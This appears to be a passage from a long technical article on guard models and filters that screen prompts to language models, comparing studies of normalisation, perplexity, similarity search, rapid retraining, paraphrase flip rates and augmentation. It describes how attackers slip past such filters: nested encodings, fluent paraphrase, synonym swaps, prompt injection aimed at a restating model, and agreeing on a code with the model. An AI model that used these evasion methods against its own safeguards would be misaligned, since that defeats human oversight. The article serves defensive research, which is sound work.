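| Base64 | 0% | 17.6% |

Across all 2,400 cases, PerceptFence removed 39.8% of the hidden data, Presidio removed 26.0%, and a set of basic patterns without normalisation removed 14.0%. Normalisation clearly helped, but PerceptFence still missed at least a third of the data in every row, including the rows for alterations it was built to handle. Alterations designed by an outsider might well lower these figures.

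The results also depend on small details of the test. In an early version, Negi and Beshane put the direction-changing characters around the hidden data instead of between its letters, and PerceptFence scored 100% on that part of the test. After they corrected the mistake, it scored 8.7%.

Developers can add a decoder for each common scheme, but a sender can always invent another one. A program that knows every scheme involved can still fail when one disguise is nested inside another. Four of AgentTrust's nine wrong verdicts on the smaller set of commands came from such nesting, where its rules removed only the outer layer.

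One remedy is to send whatever the rules don't block to a language model. Yang tried this with DeepSeek-V3, a general-purpose model. On the 630 commands, the share of dangerous ones that got through fell from 6.4% to 0.3%, but the share of safe ones that the system didn't allow outright rose from 2.1% to 4.8%. Much of that increase came from routine commands that the model classified as risky without having any information about the project. Commands sent to the model took about 1.6 seconds each on average.

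### Treating the disguise as evidence

A filter can detect that a message is disguised without working out what it says. The simplest sign is a large difference between the original and the restored copy. In the parcel question, the first five steps changed five of the ten words, while in an ordinary English message they would change almost none. Some changes are stronger evidence than others. A Greek letter in the middle of an English word is rarely accidental, whereas wide letters are common in Japanese typing.

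The Unicode Consortium's test for mixed scripts lists the scripts that use each character and checks whether all the characters share one. Text with no shared script is mixed, as in "ρarcel", which begins with a Greek letter. Digits and punctuation count as part of every script, so "p4rcel" passes. Japanese also passes, because the test treats its three scripts as one writing system. The Consortium also suggests looking for digits from two different number systems and for more than four accents on one letter.

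Those tests are meant for names, such as web addresses, and need care when applied to whole messages. A Russian customer asking about an "iPhone" has a legitimate reason to use two alphabets in one sentence, so a filter should test each word separately. Even then, a brand name such as "Toys-Я-Us" would count as mixed. The filter can also count invisible characters that appear where the language doesn't need them, or measure the distribution of letters, digits and symbols. Base64, for example, has long runs without spaces and an unusual mix of capitals, lowercase letters and digits.

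*ClawGuard* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026), which checks an AI agent's tool calls before they run, combines several such signs into a score. In shell commands, it looks for character codes, Base64 that feeds into another command, empty quotation marks inside words, and other common disguises. It adds up a weight for each sign and rates the command's obfuscation as none, low, medium or high. A command rated medium or high needs the user's approval, even if ClawGuard can't determine what the command does, so it may stop disguises that nobody has seen before.

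The drawback is that ClawGuard interrupts users to ask for approval. Zhao and colleagues measured how well agents did ordinary web, operating-system and coding tasks under ClawGuard. When they refused every approval request, the agents kept 87.4% of their original performance on average, and 78.5% on web tasks. When they allowed up to three approvals per task, the average rose to 95.1%. These results are for the whole system, which also asks for approval when an agent tries to use a file or website outside its task. Zhao and colleagues didn't test the obfuscation score separately, so its own benefits and drawbacks are unknown. They also refused every request automatically in their security tests, whereas a busy user might approve a strange command without reading it.

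### Perplexity

Perplexity is a more general measure of strangeness. A language model reads a text one token at a time and assigns a probability to each token, given the ones before it. If the text has N tokens and the model gives them the probabilities p₁ to p_N, then

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) )

Perplexity is one divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities the model assigns to the tokens. For three tokens with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the perplexity is 4, the same as if the model had chosen among four equally likely tokens each time. If the last probability were 1/32,000 instead, the perplexity would be about 63.

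Random-looking strings have high perplexity because nothing in them helps the model predict what comes next. Examples include many encoded messages and the meaningless strings that some attackers add to their requests. But perplexity is averaged over the whole message, so a short disguised part of a long message may barely change it. If 99 tokens each have a probability of 1/20 and one has a probability of 1/32,000, perplexity rises only from 20 to about 21.5. A filter can avoid this by measuring short stretches separately, though more measurements mean more chances of a false alarm.

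Perplexity does little to help detect fluent paraphrase. "Your order will be at the door around midday" uses common words in a common order, so it is about as predictable to a language model as "Your parcel arrives at noon." An attacker can also have a language model write the paraphrase, and such models tend to produce likely words. Harmless text can have high perplexity, including tracking numbers, computer code and languages that are rare in the model's training data. Zhang and colleagues measured the error rates of a perplexity filter when they compared it with JailGuard.

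### Harmless text that looks altered

The steps that restore altered text can damage text that nobody altered. NFKC turns superscripts into ordinary characters, so "2⁵", which equals 32, becomes "25". The Unicode Consortium warns that programs "must not" apply NFKC blindly to arbitrary text, and recommends it mainly for restricted uses such as identifiers. Applying it only to the filter's private copy limits the harm, because the target model still receives "2⁵".

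PerceptFence has no such protection, because the assistant never sees the original. On types of screen that Negi and Beshane hadn't used in development, PerceptFence deleted the name "payments-db" all 50 times it appeared, because the word "secret" before it made the name look like a password. It also deleted a server's address all 45 times, mistaking it for part of an email address. A support engineer looking at such a screen would have lost the detail they needed to ask about.

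Accidental changes to text can also cause a filter to miss it. In the same test, software that reads text from images turned the hyphens around some private keys into longer dashes. PerceptFence's rule matched only ordinary hyphens, so it missed nine of the 26 lines from private keys.

An operator can reduce false alarms by adjusting the signals to suit the service. Base64 is unusual in questions to a delivery firm but normal in a coding assistant, where people paste in images and configuration files. A suspicious signal can also trigger a slower check or a request to rephrase instead of a block. Retyping a question is much less disruptive for a customer than an unexplained refusal.

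### When a language model restates the request

The text given to a restating model may come from an attacker and may include an instruction to describe the request as harmless, which is a prompt injection aimed at the filter. Developers can limit the damage by giving the restating model no tools and requiring a fixed answer format. They should also check the original message rather than clear it based on the restatement alone.

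The model may also soften a request even when no one is attacking it. Suppose someone writes, "How do I make my flatmate stop taking my parcels, whatever it takes?" The model might reply, "The user wants advice about a disagreement with a flatmate." This summary is fair but drops "whatever it takes", the only part a filter might flag. Asking the model to list each action and condition in the request, as well as summarising it, makes such omissions less likely. AgentTrust, ClawGuard and PerceptFence don't restate messages in this way, so their results can't show how often this softening happens.

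Accurate restatements of the same message can still differ in wording. The model might restate "Your order will be at the door around midday" as "The parcel arrives at noon" or "The delivery will come at twelve." Both are plain English, but a filter that searches for "parcel" would match only the first.

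## Comparing a new input with known harmful content

A filter can allow for differences in wording by counting near matches as well as exact ones. The operator keeps a store of messages known to be harmful, and a program measures how similar each new message is to each stored one. The filter flags the new message if its closest match scores at or above a threshold. The oldest measures compare characters or words, and newer ones compare meaning.

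### Counting edits

Edit distance is the smallest number of changes that turn one text into another, where a change usually means inserting, deleting or replacing one character. The strings "p4rcel", "par cel" and "parcell" are each one edit from "parcel", so a filter that tolerates one edit catches all three without listing them. But "casing" is also one edit from "casino", so a filter for casino adverts with the same tolerance would flag a question about window casing.

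The measure also works on whole messages. "Please send the report before noon today" and "Please send the report by noon today" are 5 edits apart, and the longer message has 40 characters. However, moving a paragraph from the beginning of a message to the end can produce nearly as large a distance as deleting the paragraph and typing it again.

Edit distance is slow on long texts. The standard method fills a table with a cell for every pair of characters, so comparing two messages of 2,000 characters takes four million cells, and checking one new message against 10,000 stored ones of that length would take 40 billion. In its lecture notes on near-duplicate text, the University of Windsor (2024) lists spelling correction as a use for edit distance and inefficiency as its drawback.

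### Overlapping word pairs

Search engines needed a faster method because many web pages are copies with only a date or a few characters changed. Stanford NLP's *Near-duplicates and shingling* describes how a program can break two texts into overlapping runs of words, called shingles, and compare the two sets. With two-word shingles, "Please send the report before noon today" becomes "please send", "send the", "the report", "report before", "before noon" and "noon today". The Jaccard similarity of two texts is the number of shingles they share divided by the number of distinct shingles across both texts. The table compares three other messages with this one.

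| Message | Shared pairs | Distinct pairs in both | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Please send the report by noon today | 4 | 8 | 0.5 |
| Please don't send the report before noon today | 5 | 8 | 0.63 |
| I need that document by midday | 0 | 11 | 0 |

The message that asks for the opposite scores highest, and the full paraphrase scores zero. Jaccard similarity measures copying, and works better on long texts than on short ones. Changing "before" to "by" halves the score of a seven-word message, but changing one word in a 200-word message lowers it only to about 0.98.

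Padding a stored message with other text lowers the score. If a sender pastes a stored message with six word pairs into a page with 300 other pairs, the score is about 0.02. A filter can avoid this by dividing the number of shared pairs by the number in the stored message alone, which gives a score of 1.

Comparing these sets with every stored message still takes time, so search engines estimate the score with a method called MinHash. A program gives every word pair a random number and keeps only the lowest number in each message. The probability that two messages have the same lowest number equals their Jaccard similarity. In the first row of the table, each of the eight distinct pairs is equally likely to have the lowest number. The messages' lowest numbers match if that pair is one of the four they share and differ otherwise, so the probability of a match is 4/8, or 0.5.

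A single match or mismatch is weak evidence, so Stanford NLP suggests repeating the process with 200 random numberings and counting the matches. For these two messages, the estimate would usually fall within 0.07 of the true score. The store holds 200 numbers for each message, whatever its length, and an index can find the stored messages that share any of those numbers with the new one.

### Matching images

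A perceptual hash records roughly what a picture looks like, whereas an ordinary hash changes completely when the picture is resized. A simple version shrinks the picture to an 8-by-8 grid of grey squares, then writes 1 for each square that is brighter than average and 0 for each of the rest. To compare two pictures, a program counts how many of the 64 digits differ. Resizing, compressing or slightly brightening a photo changes few of them.

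The best-known system is PhotoDNA, which Microsoft and Hany Farid of Dartmouth College began developing in 2009. Online services use it to find copies of known images of child sexual abuse.

Perceptual hashes tolerate some changes much better than others. Heavy cropping or rotation can change many digits of a hash, and unrelated pictures sometimes have similar hashes. In one case, a photographic portrait of a woman nearly matched a watercolour of a butterfly. In August 2021 Apple announced NeuralHash, a system that used a neural network to hash customers' photos. Researchers soon showed that barely visible changes could make a picture avoid a match or match an unrelated one. Apple cancelled the plan in December 2022, after strong privacy objections.

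A perceptual hash is also a poor way to recognise a request written in an image. Many screenshots of black text on a white page look alike when reduced to a grid of 8 by 8 squares, even if the wording differs. It makes more sense to extract the text and compare that.

### Comparing meanings

An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text. The model that produces it has learned from many examples to give similar lists to texts with similar meanings. The usual way to compare two embeddings is cosine similarity, which measures how far they point in the same direction:

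cosine similarity = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ) / (length of a × length of b)

For the short lists (3, 4) and (4, 3), the top of the fraction is 24 and each length is 5, so the similarity is 24/25, or 0.96. The similarity of (3, 4) and (−4, 3) is 0. Real embeddings often have about a thousand numbers, most of which have no meaning a person could name.

With a good embedding, "I need that document by midday" can score close to "Please send the report before noon today" although they share no words. This is the main advantage of embeddings over edit distance and Jaccard similarity. But "Please don't send the report before noon today" will probably also score close to the original request, because both are about the same report and deadline. Similarly, "How can I stop people stealing parcels from my porch?" is close to "How can I steal parcels from people's porches?" The embedding mostly reflects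 the topic, and people ask harmless questions about nearly every topic that also attracts harmful ones.

### How well a store of known attacks works

*Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) describes the usual method. The operator gathers known attacks from public collections and from staff who test the system, computes an embedding for each, and compares every incoming prompt with these embeddings. The operator can add newly discovered attacks without retraining. The paper lists detecting paraphrases and attacks in other languages among the method's advantages.

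In *Cross-Lingual Jailbreak Detection via Semantic Codebooks*, Alanova, Minko and colleagues (2026) tested that method with a fixed store of 13,811 English attack prompts. They scored each new prompt by its highest cosine similarity to any prompt in the store. The test prompts came from four public collections, in English and in machine translations into Russian, Chinese and Arabic. The table gives recall with thresholds chosen to flag at most 1% of harmless prompts.

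| Test collection | English | Translated |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts from the same source as the store | 25.6% | 20.1–22.8% |
| Prompt injections, mostly from standard templates | 91.9% | 78.5–87.7% |
| JailbreakBench, with varied harmful requests | 23.0% | 14.0–21.0% |
| Aegis 2.0, with the most varied unsafe content | 3.3% | 4.5–6.4% |

Translation lowered recall by only a few points in most cases, so the embeddings carried meaning across languages. The variety of the attacks affected recall far more. The filter caught nine in ten attacks where attackers had reused standard templates, but fewer than one in ten in the most varied collection.

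The low figure in the first row is surprising, since those prompts came from the same source as the store. The likely reason is that the harmless prompts in that collection also resemble the stored attacks. At a much looser threshold, the filter caught 98.1% of the collection's English attacks but flagged 80.1% of its harmless prompts. Alanova and colleagues report that the filter prevented 96% of otherwise successful attacks in this collection. That is hard to reconcile with a recall of 20 to 26%, so the 96% figure probably also comes from the looser threshold.

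Adding more attacks to the store doesn't solve this. With a quarter of the stored prompts, the same loose threshold gave 94.8% recall and flagged 63.2% of harmless prompts. Using the full store raised recall by about 3 points but flagged another 17 in every 100 harmless prompts. Because a message's score is its highest similarity to any stored prompt, a new entry can raise the scores of messages close to it but can never lower a score. An operator who keeps enlarging the store therefore also has to keep raising the threshold.

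*GuardrailAgent* (Chang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) adds a second store, which holds summaries of attack strategies that a language model extracted from research papers. The system first compares a prompt with the three most similar known attacks. If the match isn't close enough, a language model checks whether the prompt follows any of the described strategies. With one of the three target models tested, the system caught 93.1% of attacks before the model answered, compared with 67.6% for Llama Guard 4. It also flagged 1.6% of harmless prompts, compared with 0.1% for Llama Guard 4. Another language model wrote those harmless prompts, and real ones may be harder.

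Detection again depended on how varied the attacks were. Including catches by a further check on the answer, the system detected every attack from four methods that reuse a template or keep the same underlying instruction, and 70 to 91% of attacks from two methods in which a language model repeatedly rewrites the prompt. Chang and colleagues also replaced words with synonyms to make attacks less similar to the stored ones. More attacks then got past the first comparison, but the input check as a whole caught slightly more than before because the language model still recognised the strategy. This extra step slows the input check, which took 6.8 seconds per prompt on average, mostly spent waiting for an outside model.

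### Multiplying a few observed attacks

A store can also supply examples for training a filter. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) noted that attackers had broken several well-regarded defences within hours of release. They proposed that developers watch for new kinds of attack and block each kind soon after it appears, instead of trying to build a filter that nobody can evade.

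Peng and colleagues' experiment covered six attack strategies. For each one, a language model received an observed attack, summarised how it worked, and wrote similar attacks around other harmful requests, with 1,000 attempts per strategy. They call this proliferation. The copies share a strategy but contain different requests, so a filter that learns from them is less likely to rely on the topic.

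They then tried five ways of using the copies. A language model could write regular expressions to match them, or a passage that would neutralise the attack when added to each user's prompt. A small classifier could learn from the copies' embeddings. Developers could give a guard model the five copies most similar to the new prompt before it classifies that prompt, or train the guard model further on the copies and on harmless prompts.

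Further training worked best. After seeing one example of each strategy, the retrained guard model cut the success rate of new attacks using the same strategies by 99.6%, averaged over three target models. On unseen variants, such as a different cipher, the reduction was 93.6%. The regular expressions also cut the success rate more than fifteenfold on the original strategies, but both they and the embedding classifier did much worse on the variants.

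Most of the benefit came from increasing the number of copies. When retrained on only the observed attacks, with no copies, the guard model let 12% of attacks succeed. With the full 1,000 attempts, about 1.3% succeeded. The system refused slightly more harmless prompts than before. Peng and colleagues point out that the filter had been trained on harmless prompts from the same collection they used to measure refusals, which probably helped keep the increase small.

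The experiment assumes that somebody notices the first attack. It also tests variants the researchers defined in advance, and an attacker who knew how the filter learned might look for an attack the copies don't cover. The approach makes most sense where a single harmful answer does little damage, because the first attackers succeed before the filter has anything to learn from.

### Rapid response in 2025 and 2026

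*JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) measured how quickly a filter goes out of date, using 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts dated from February to December 2023. A detector trained on the first month missed 0.2% of attacks at first and 5.5% nine months later. When the researchers retrained it every week on its own labels, with no further human labelling, it missed 0.3% over the whole period at a false positive rate of 0.1%, compared with about 4% for the fixed detector. Weekly retraining on correct human labels did no better than retraining on the detector's own.

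The data probably favour this method, because about 3,000 of the 3,900 attacks reuse 76 jailbreak texts from one website, with a new harmful request attached each time. The researchers also chose the more popular texts more often. So in most weeks, most of the attacks were variants of ones the detector had already been given.

Other methods differ in what they do after a new prompt matches known examples or fails to match them. *Scalable Defense against In-the-wild Jailbreaking Attacks with Safety Context Retrieval* (2025) retrieves stored examples similar to the new prompt and uses them to show the target model how to respond safely. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) looks for prompts unlike its training data and then updates the guard model.

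*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of rapid response that Sangfor Technologies, a Chinese security company, uses on live traffic to update its guard model. Staff confirm that a new kind of harmful request is getting through and supply at least 30 examples. Language models then write about 4,000 training messages, half of them harmless. Another program checks these messages and keeps mainly those that the current guard model gets wrong. The company trains a new version on the messages it keeps and the examples from every earlier update.

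Each update takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work, compared with 40 to 90 hours under the old manual process. These times are measured from when staff begin to confirm a threat, so they exclude any period when it went unnoticed. Between April and June 2026, the system handled 14 of 15 new threats without further help. The exception was an attack in a language in which the models that wrote the training data were not proficient.

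The harmless messages for gambling are all about gambling too, but they ask for things like help discouraging it. This is important to the method because a filter can't pass the test just by recognising the topic. Measuring similarity to a store of known harmful content fails on such messages. The table gives results for two of the threats, on test sets drawn mainly from real traffic.

| Threat | Harmful requests caught, before and after | Harmless requests flagged, before and after |
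|---|---|---|
| Help with gambling | 42.6%, then 98.9% | 17.8%, then 1.5% |
| Role-play used as a disguise | 97.4%, then 97.7% | 66.9%, then 1.7% |

In the role-play case, the old filter already caught nearly every attack, but only by treating most role-play as an attack. These results come from the company's own product and test sets. The new filter also did well on three sets of attacks based on other researchers' methods, and its scores on six general safety tests stayed about the same or rose slightly.

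### Finding relatives of a known attack

If embeddings mostly reflect the topic, a search for an attack's neighbours finds other requests on the same topic, but a defender often wants prompts that use the same trick to ask for something else. Damianakis and Psounis tested whether an embedding can capture the trick. They took the 4,663 benchmark templates they had labelled for their PIAtlas taxonomy, with the specific requests removed, and instructed an embedding model to represent how each prompt is built rather than what it asks for. A standard clustering algorithm then sorted the embeddings into 33 groups without using the labels.

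On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is a perfect match with the taxonomy, the groups scored 0.51 with the instruction and 0.36 when the same model ran without it. An operator could therefore improve a search for related attacks by changing the instruction, without further training.

Much of that agreement reflects where the templates came from. Grouping them by benchmark alone scores 0.40, because each benchmark reuses a few techniques. Within a benchmark, two templates with the same combination of techniques were in the same group 98% of the time, compared with 39% for templates with different combinations. Across benchmarks, templates with the same combination shared a group only 0.3% of the time, compared with 15% for random pairs. The grouping depended more on each benchmark's typical wording than on the technique. A defender who finds one attack could use such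 a search to find others by the same author or from the same tool, but would probably miss the same technique in another person's words. The experiment included no harmless text, so it didn't measure how many harmless messages the search would also return.

### Attacks with no neighbour in the store

A new kind of attack may not resemble anything in the store. Its highest similarity score is then no higher than an ordinary harmless message's, so a threshold low enough to catch it would flag ordinary messages too. Proliferation can't generate variants of the attack until someone has found an example. Self-training, which retrains a filter on its own verdicts, can make matters worse, because the filter labels the new attack harmless and then learns from that label. Piet and colleagues therefore recommend self-training only for gradual change, and built a separate detector that looks for new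 attacks by examining the target model's answers.

Sangfor's system uses distance from known text as a warning sign. It measures each message's average distance from the 10 most similar messages in the filter's training data. A message counts as unfamiliar if it is further away than 99% of the training messages are from their own neighbours. About 1,000 of every 100,000 messages would count as unfamiliar even if the traffic had not changed. The system therefore groups similar unfamiliar messages and alerts staff only when a group reaches 30 messages. Staff then decide whether the group is a new kind of harm, a harmless change in what customers ask about, or noise.

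This check works best for new subjects. An attack that uses new wording for a familiar subject may not be far from the training data, so Sangfor relies on customers, its own testers and published research to find such attacks. *AdaptiveGuard*'s detector looks for prompts that seem unusual in form, so it can miss new subjects written in ordinary language. When Ming and colleagues tested it on two new kinds of misinformation written as ordinary text, it flagged nothing as unusual and never updated.

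## Training classifiers to give the same verdict on reworded text

A guard model can classify a message that resembles no stored example. It should give "Your parcel arrives at noon" and "Your order will be at the door around midday" the same verdict, but a change of wording alone can reverse it. *Guarding the Meaning* (Pinneri and Louizos, 2025) gives the example of two refusals that a chat assistant might write. A guard model gave "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" a safety score of 0.98 and "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" a score of 0.41, which counts as unsafe because it is below 0.5.

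The label flip rate is the share of inputs whose verdict changes when only the wording changes. Pinneri and Louizos count an input as flipped if at least one of its paraphrases gets a different verdict from the original, so the rate depends on how many paraphrases they try. If each paraphrase had an independent 5% chance of flipping the verdict, the flip rate would be 5% with one paraphrase per input and about 40% with ten.

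### Flip rates in six guard models

Pinneri and Louizos of Qualcomm AI Research reworded the answers that a guard model checks, not the requests. The texts came from ToxiGen, a dataset for testing hate-speech detectors. A small language model, Qwen 1.5 4B, rephrased each text and then discarded any paraphrase it classified as different in meaning. The table groups the original texts by safety score, where 1 means certainly safe.

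| Guard model | Confidently unsafe (0 to 0.25) | Ambiguous | Confidently safe (0.75 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 50.0% | 83.3% | 0.25% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 75.0% | 76.9% | 0.80% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 8B | 60.0% | 23.6% | 0.06% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 35.7% | 48.6% | 0.77% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 38.9% | 50.0% | 0.58% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 53.1% | 51.4% | 0.49% |

The high percentages in the first column probably describe very few inputs. Pinneri and Louizos don't report how many inputs fall in each band, but several of the percentages fit tiny groups. For example, 35.7% is 5 of 14, and 76.9% is 10 of 13. Larger groups could produce the same figures, though that would be odd in so many rows. The safe band must be far bigger, because a flip rate as low as 0.06% requires more than 1,500 inputs, even if only one flipped. If all six models scored the same texts, most of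 the texts were confidently safe, and the flip rate over all of them was probably below 10%. Pinneri and Louizos report an average of 44.5% for Llama Guard 3 8B because they give the three bands equal weight.

Flips in the unsafe band still matter because those are the cases where rewording gets harmful text past the filter, but some of them may be correct. Pinneri and Louizos checked their judge on 1,379 sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity. Of the pairs the judge accepted as equivalent, people had rated only 64% as very similar. Accepting only the judge's most confident answers raised this to 83% or more, but excluded most of the true paraphrases. In one pair from the study, Llama Guard 3 8B scored "Don't let anyone in" at 0.21 and "Prevent any unauthorized access" at 0.90. The second sentence lets authorised people in, so a different score isn't obviously a mistake.

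### Training on agreement

Pinneri and Louizos then trained each guard model to give all the paraphrases of a text the same score. The method needs no human labels. The guard model scores every paraphrase in a set, a program combines the scores p₁ to pₙ into one target t, and training adjusts the model to reduce the average distance from the target:

loss = (|p₁ − t| + |p₂ − t| + … + |pₙ − t|) / n

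If five paraphrases score 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.8 and 0.9, using their mean of 0.46 as the target would pull the three low scores up towards "safe". Pinneri and Louizos instead convert the scores to log-odds, ln(p/(1−p)), and choose the target based on their skew. If a few scores are much higher than the rest, as here, the target is the 25th percentile, or 0.2. If a few are much lower, it is the 75th percentile, and if the scores are roughly symmetric, it is the 40th. For these five scores, the loss starts at 0.3 and falls to zero once they all equal 0.2.

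A guard model that scored every text as perfectly safe would have zero loss, so zero loss doesn't mean that the shared score is right. Training towards the mean moved scores partway towards this outcome. It left some models with no texts in the confidently unsafe band, and their accuracy fell slightly.

With the more cautious target, the average of the three bands fell from 36.1% to 14.9% across the six models. The next table instead divides the texts at 0.5, where the verdict changes. Accuracy is measured on BeaverTails, a separate collection of human-labelled answers.

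| Guard model | Flips among texts scored unsafe, before and after | Flips among texts scored safe, before and after | Accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 59.1%, then 50.0% | 0.5%, then 1.6% | 72.5%, then 74.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 79.5%, then 36.8% | 1.3%, then 2.9% | 68.7%, then 72.0% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 8B | 79.7%, then 65.4% | 1.5%, then 2.3% | 80.8%, then 82.9% |
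| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 67.4%, then 46.8% | 4.3%, then 3.6% | 79.9%, then 79.8% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 59.4%, then 35.7% | 1.1%, then 1.8% | 47.7%, then 49.1% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 63.6%, then 33.8% | 0.8%, then 3.6% | 48.0%, then 49.1% |

Flips among texts scored safe became more common in five of the six models. Most texts are in that group, so the total number of flips may not have fallen. For Llama Guard 3 1B, the smallest whole numbers that fit the figures in the first column are 31 flips among 39 texts before training and 32 among 87 afterwards. If those are the real counts, about as many texts flipped as before, and the rate fell because the model scored more texts as unsafe after training.

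The flip rate within a band can fall without any verdict changing. Temperature scaling, a standard correction for overconfident models, moves every score towards 0.5 but never across it. It cut ShieldGemma 2B's flip rate in the ambiguous band from 51% to 3% by moving other texts into that band. The gains in accuracy are better evidence that training on agreement helped, because a model can't become more accurate without changing some verdicts. But those gains are small, and ShieldGemma still got more than half of the BeaverTails answers wrong.

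### Why wording changes the verdict

A classifier learns whatever separates its harmful training examples from its harmless ones. If the harmful examples are mostly short questions and the harmless ones mostly ask for a summary or a poem, sentence form may separate them as well as meaning does, and nothing in the training pushes the classifier to use meaning instead. Rewording a message then changes the feature the classifier relies on.

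Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, tested probes for this problem. A probe is a small classifier that works from a language model's hidden states, the numbers the model computes while processing a text, so it can draw on the model's interpretation of that text. Probes trained on one harmful and one harmless collection correctly classified more than 98% of the prompts held back from those collections, but caught only 0% to 43% of the prompts in two other harmful collections. A classifier that only counted words and short phrases, much like Graham's spam filter, usually scored above 95% on the held-back prompts, so a probe could do well on them without detecting meaning.

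Next, GPT-4o replaced the harmful words in each prompt with harmless ones and kept the sentence structure, producing sentences such as "How to make a bread". The probes classified only 8 to 37% of the new sentences as harmless. When GPT-4o also reworded the harmless sentences from two of the collections, the share rose to between 83% and 100%. The meaning was harmless both times, so the difference came from the form of the sentence. Single words also had an effect, as the probes flagged 40 to 80% of a set of harmless questions with alarming vocabulary, such as "How to kill a Python process".

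When Wang and colleagues asked three of the language models directly whether a prompt was harmful, each answered correctly at least 96.5% of the time on every collection. The models therefore had the information needed to identify harmful prompts, but the probes had learned an easier pattern.

Two collections are very little training data, which may explain much of the result. The fast mode of the Ant Group filter also uses small classifiers that work from a model's internal state, but its developers trained them on hundreds of thousands of examples and had already trained the underlying model for the task. According to *SingGuard-NSFA*, even the smallest version caught 96.9% of risky requests adapted from five outside collections, although it also raised many false alarms on those collections.

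### Harmless documents around a request

A verdict can also flip when the request stays the same and only the text around it changes. Many assistants use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which looks up documents and adds them to the user's question before the model answers. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tests what happens when a guard model also reads those documents.

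They took 6,795 harmful questions, added five Wikipedia passages to each, and compared the verdicts of five guard models with and without the passages. On average, 10.9% of the verdicts flipped, with a range from 3% to 24%. About 72% of the flips turned a correct verdict into a wrong one. Llama Guard 4 had the most flips and the highest share of flips for the worse. When the models judged answers instead of questions, 8.4% of verdicts flipped. Of 150 such flips the researchers checked by hand, 64% were for the worse. Each input in this study has only one altered version, so these rates aren't comparable with those of Pinneri and Louizos.

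On 1,569 harmless questions that sound dangerous, about 14% of the verdicts flipped, but only a third of these flips were for the worse. The passages seem to push verdicts towards "safe" regardless of the question, which improves accuracy on harmless questions but reduces it on harmful ones. The researchers suggest that guard models may associate encyclopaedic text with safe content, or may default to "safe" when the input becomes complicated. Length explains little of the effect, because one passage caused nearly as many flips as ten. Randomly chosen passages also caused flips, though somewhat fewer in most models.

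Neither remedy tested worked well. Giving the larger of two general-purpose models more time to reason lowered its flip rate on questions by about half a percentage point. Telling the guard models to ignore the documents reduced flips in three of the five models, but in four of the five, a larger share of the remaining flips made the verdict worse. An operator can avoid the problem by having the guard model check the question without the documents. The documents then need a separate check, since an attacker may have hidden instructions in them.

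### Adding altered copies to the training data

If a classifier relies on wording because its training examples have too little variety, developers can use augmentation, which adds altered copies of the examples and gives each copy the same label as its original. If "Your parcel arrives at noon" is labelled "harmless", so are "Y0ur p4rcel arr1ves at n00n", the German translation and any paraphrase. Because the labels are fixed, a model can't do well by giving every text the same score, as it can when it is trained only to give matching scores to an original and its copies. Augmentation changes the form of a request but keeps the request itself, unlike the proliferation step in rapid response, which keeps an attacker's trick and changes the request.

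*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes how Anthropic used augmentation to train filters against requests for help with chemical weapons. The developers first write a "constitution", a plain-language list of what to allow, such as explanations of high-school chemistry, and what to block, such as help with acquiring restricted chemicals. A language model then writes requests and answers for each item, and another model removes accidental refusals.

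The developers then alter the examples by translating and paraphrasing them, varying the standing instructions, adding known jailbreak techniques, and combining several of these changes in one example. They also use a language model to generate new attacks from descriptions of old ones. To limit false alarms, they add a large pool of harmless requests collected from outside contractors. They train the input filter to block attempts to agree on a code with the model, because a second filter that reads only the answer couldn't interpret a coded answer.

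With filters on both requests and answers, the system refused more than 95% of jailbreak attempts kept out of training, compared with 14% for the model alone. It refused an extra 0.38% of real traffic and needed 23.7% more computation. These results cover the whole system, so they can't show how much of the improvement came from the altered copies.

### Harmless examples need altering too

If developers alter only the harmful examples, every training message with digits in place of letters will be harmful, so a classifier can score perfectly on those messages by flagging the digits and ignoring the request. It would then block a customer who writes "p4rcel" as a joke or because of a faulty keyboard.

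Some existing guard models behave as if they had learned to treat altered wording as a sign of harm. Bassani and Sanchez (2025), in *On Guardrail Models’ Robustness to Mutations and Adversarial Attacks*, gave 15 models 100 very harmful and 100 harmless prompts, both in plain English and with various alterations. In general, the models that caught more of the altered harmful prompts also flagged more of the altered harmless ones. The clearest case was IBM's Granite Guardian family, whose four models caught nearly all the harmful prompts with typing errors but also flagged between 7% and 62% of the harmless ones, depending on the model and the type of error. Without the errors, they flagged only 1 to 3% of the same harmless prompts. The other 11 models flagged at most 3% of the harmless prompts with typing errors, but most of them missed many more of the harmful ones. Bassani and Sanchez suspect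 that the Granite models had learned to treat disguised words as unsafe in themselves, but they can't confirm it because IBM hasn't published enough detail about the training data.

Ant Group's developers addressed a similar problem with pairs of examples. They gave 74 language models a description of each risk and asked them for a risky request and a harmless one that looks much like it. For a delivery firm, such a pair might be "Export all customer addresses and post them on this public page" and "Export today's customer addresses and print them on the parcel labels." The two requests use mostly the same words, so a classifier has to learn from the differences. Another model then labelled every example independently, and the developers discarded any example whose labels differed.

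Each small classifier in the filter's fast mode covers one type of risk. Besides harmless look-alikes, it trains on requests that carry a different risk and on ordinary harmless requests. The developers allow at most three of these contrasting examples for each risky one. The training set for prompt injection has about 106,000 risky examples, 88,000 harmless look-alikes, 100,000 examples of other risks and 115,000 ordinary requests.

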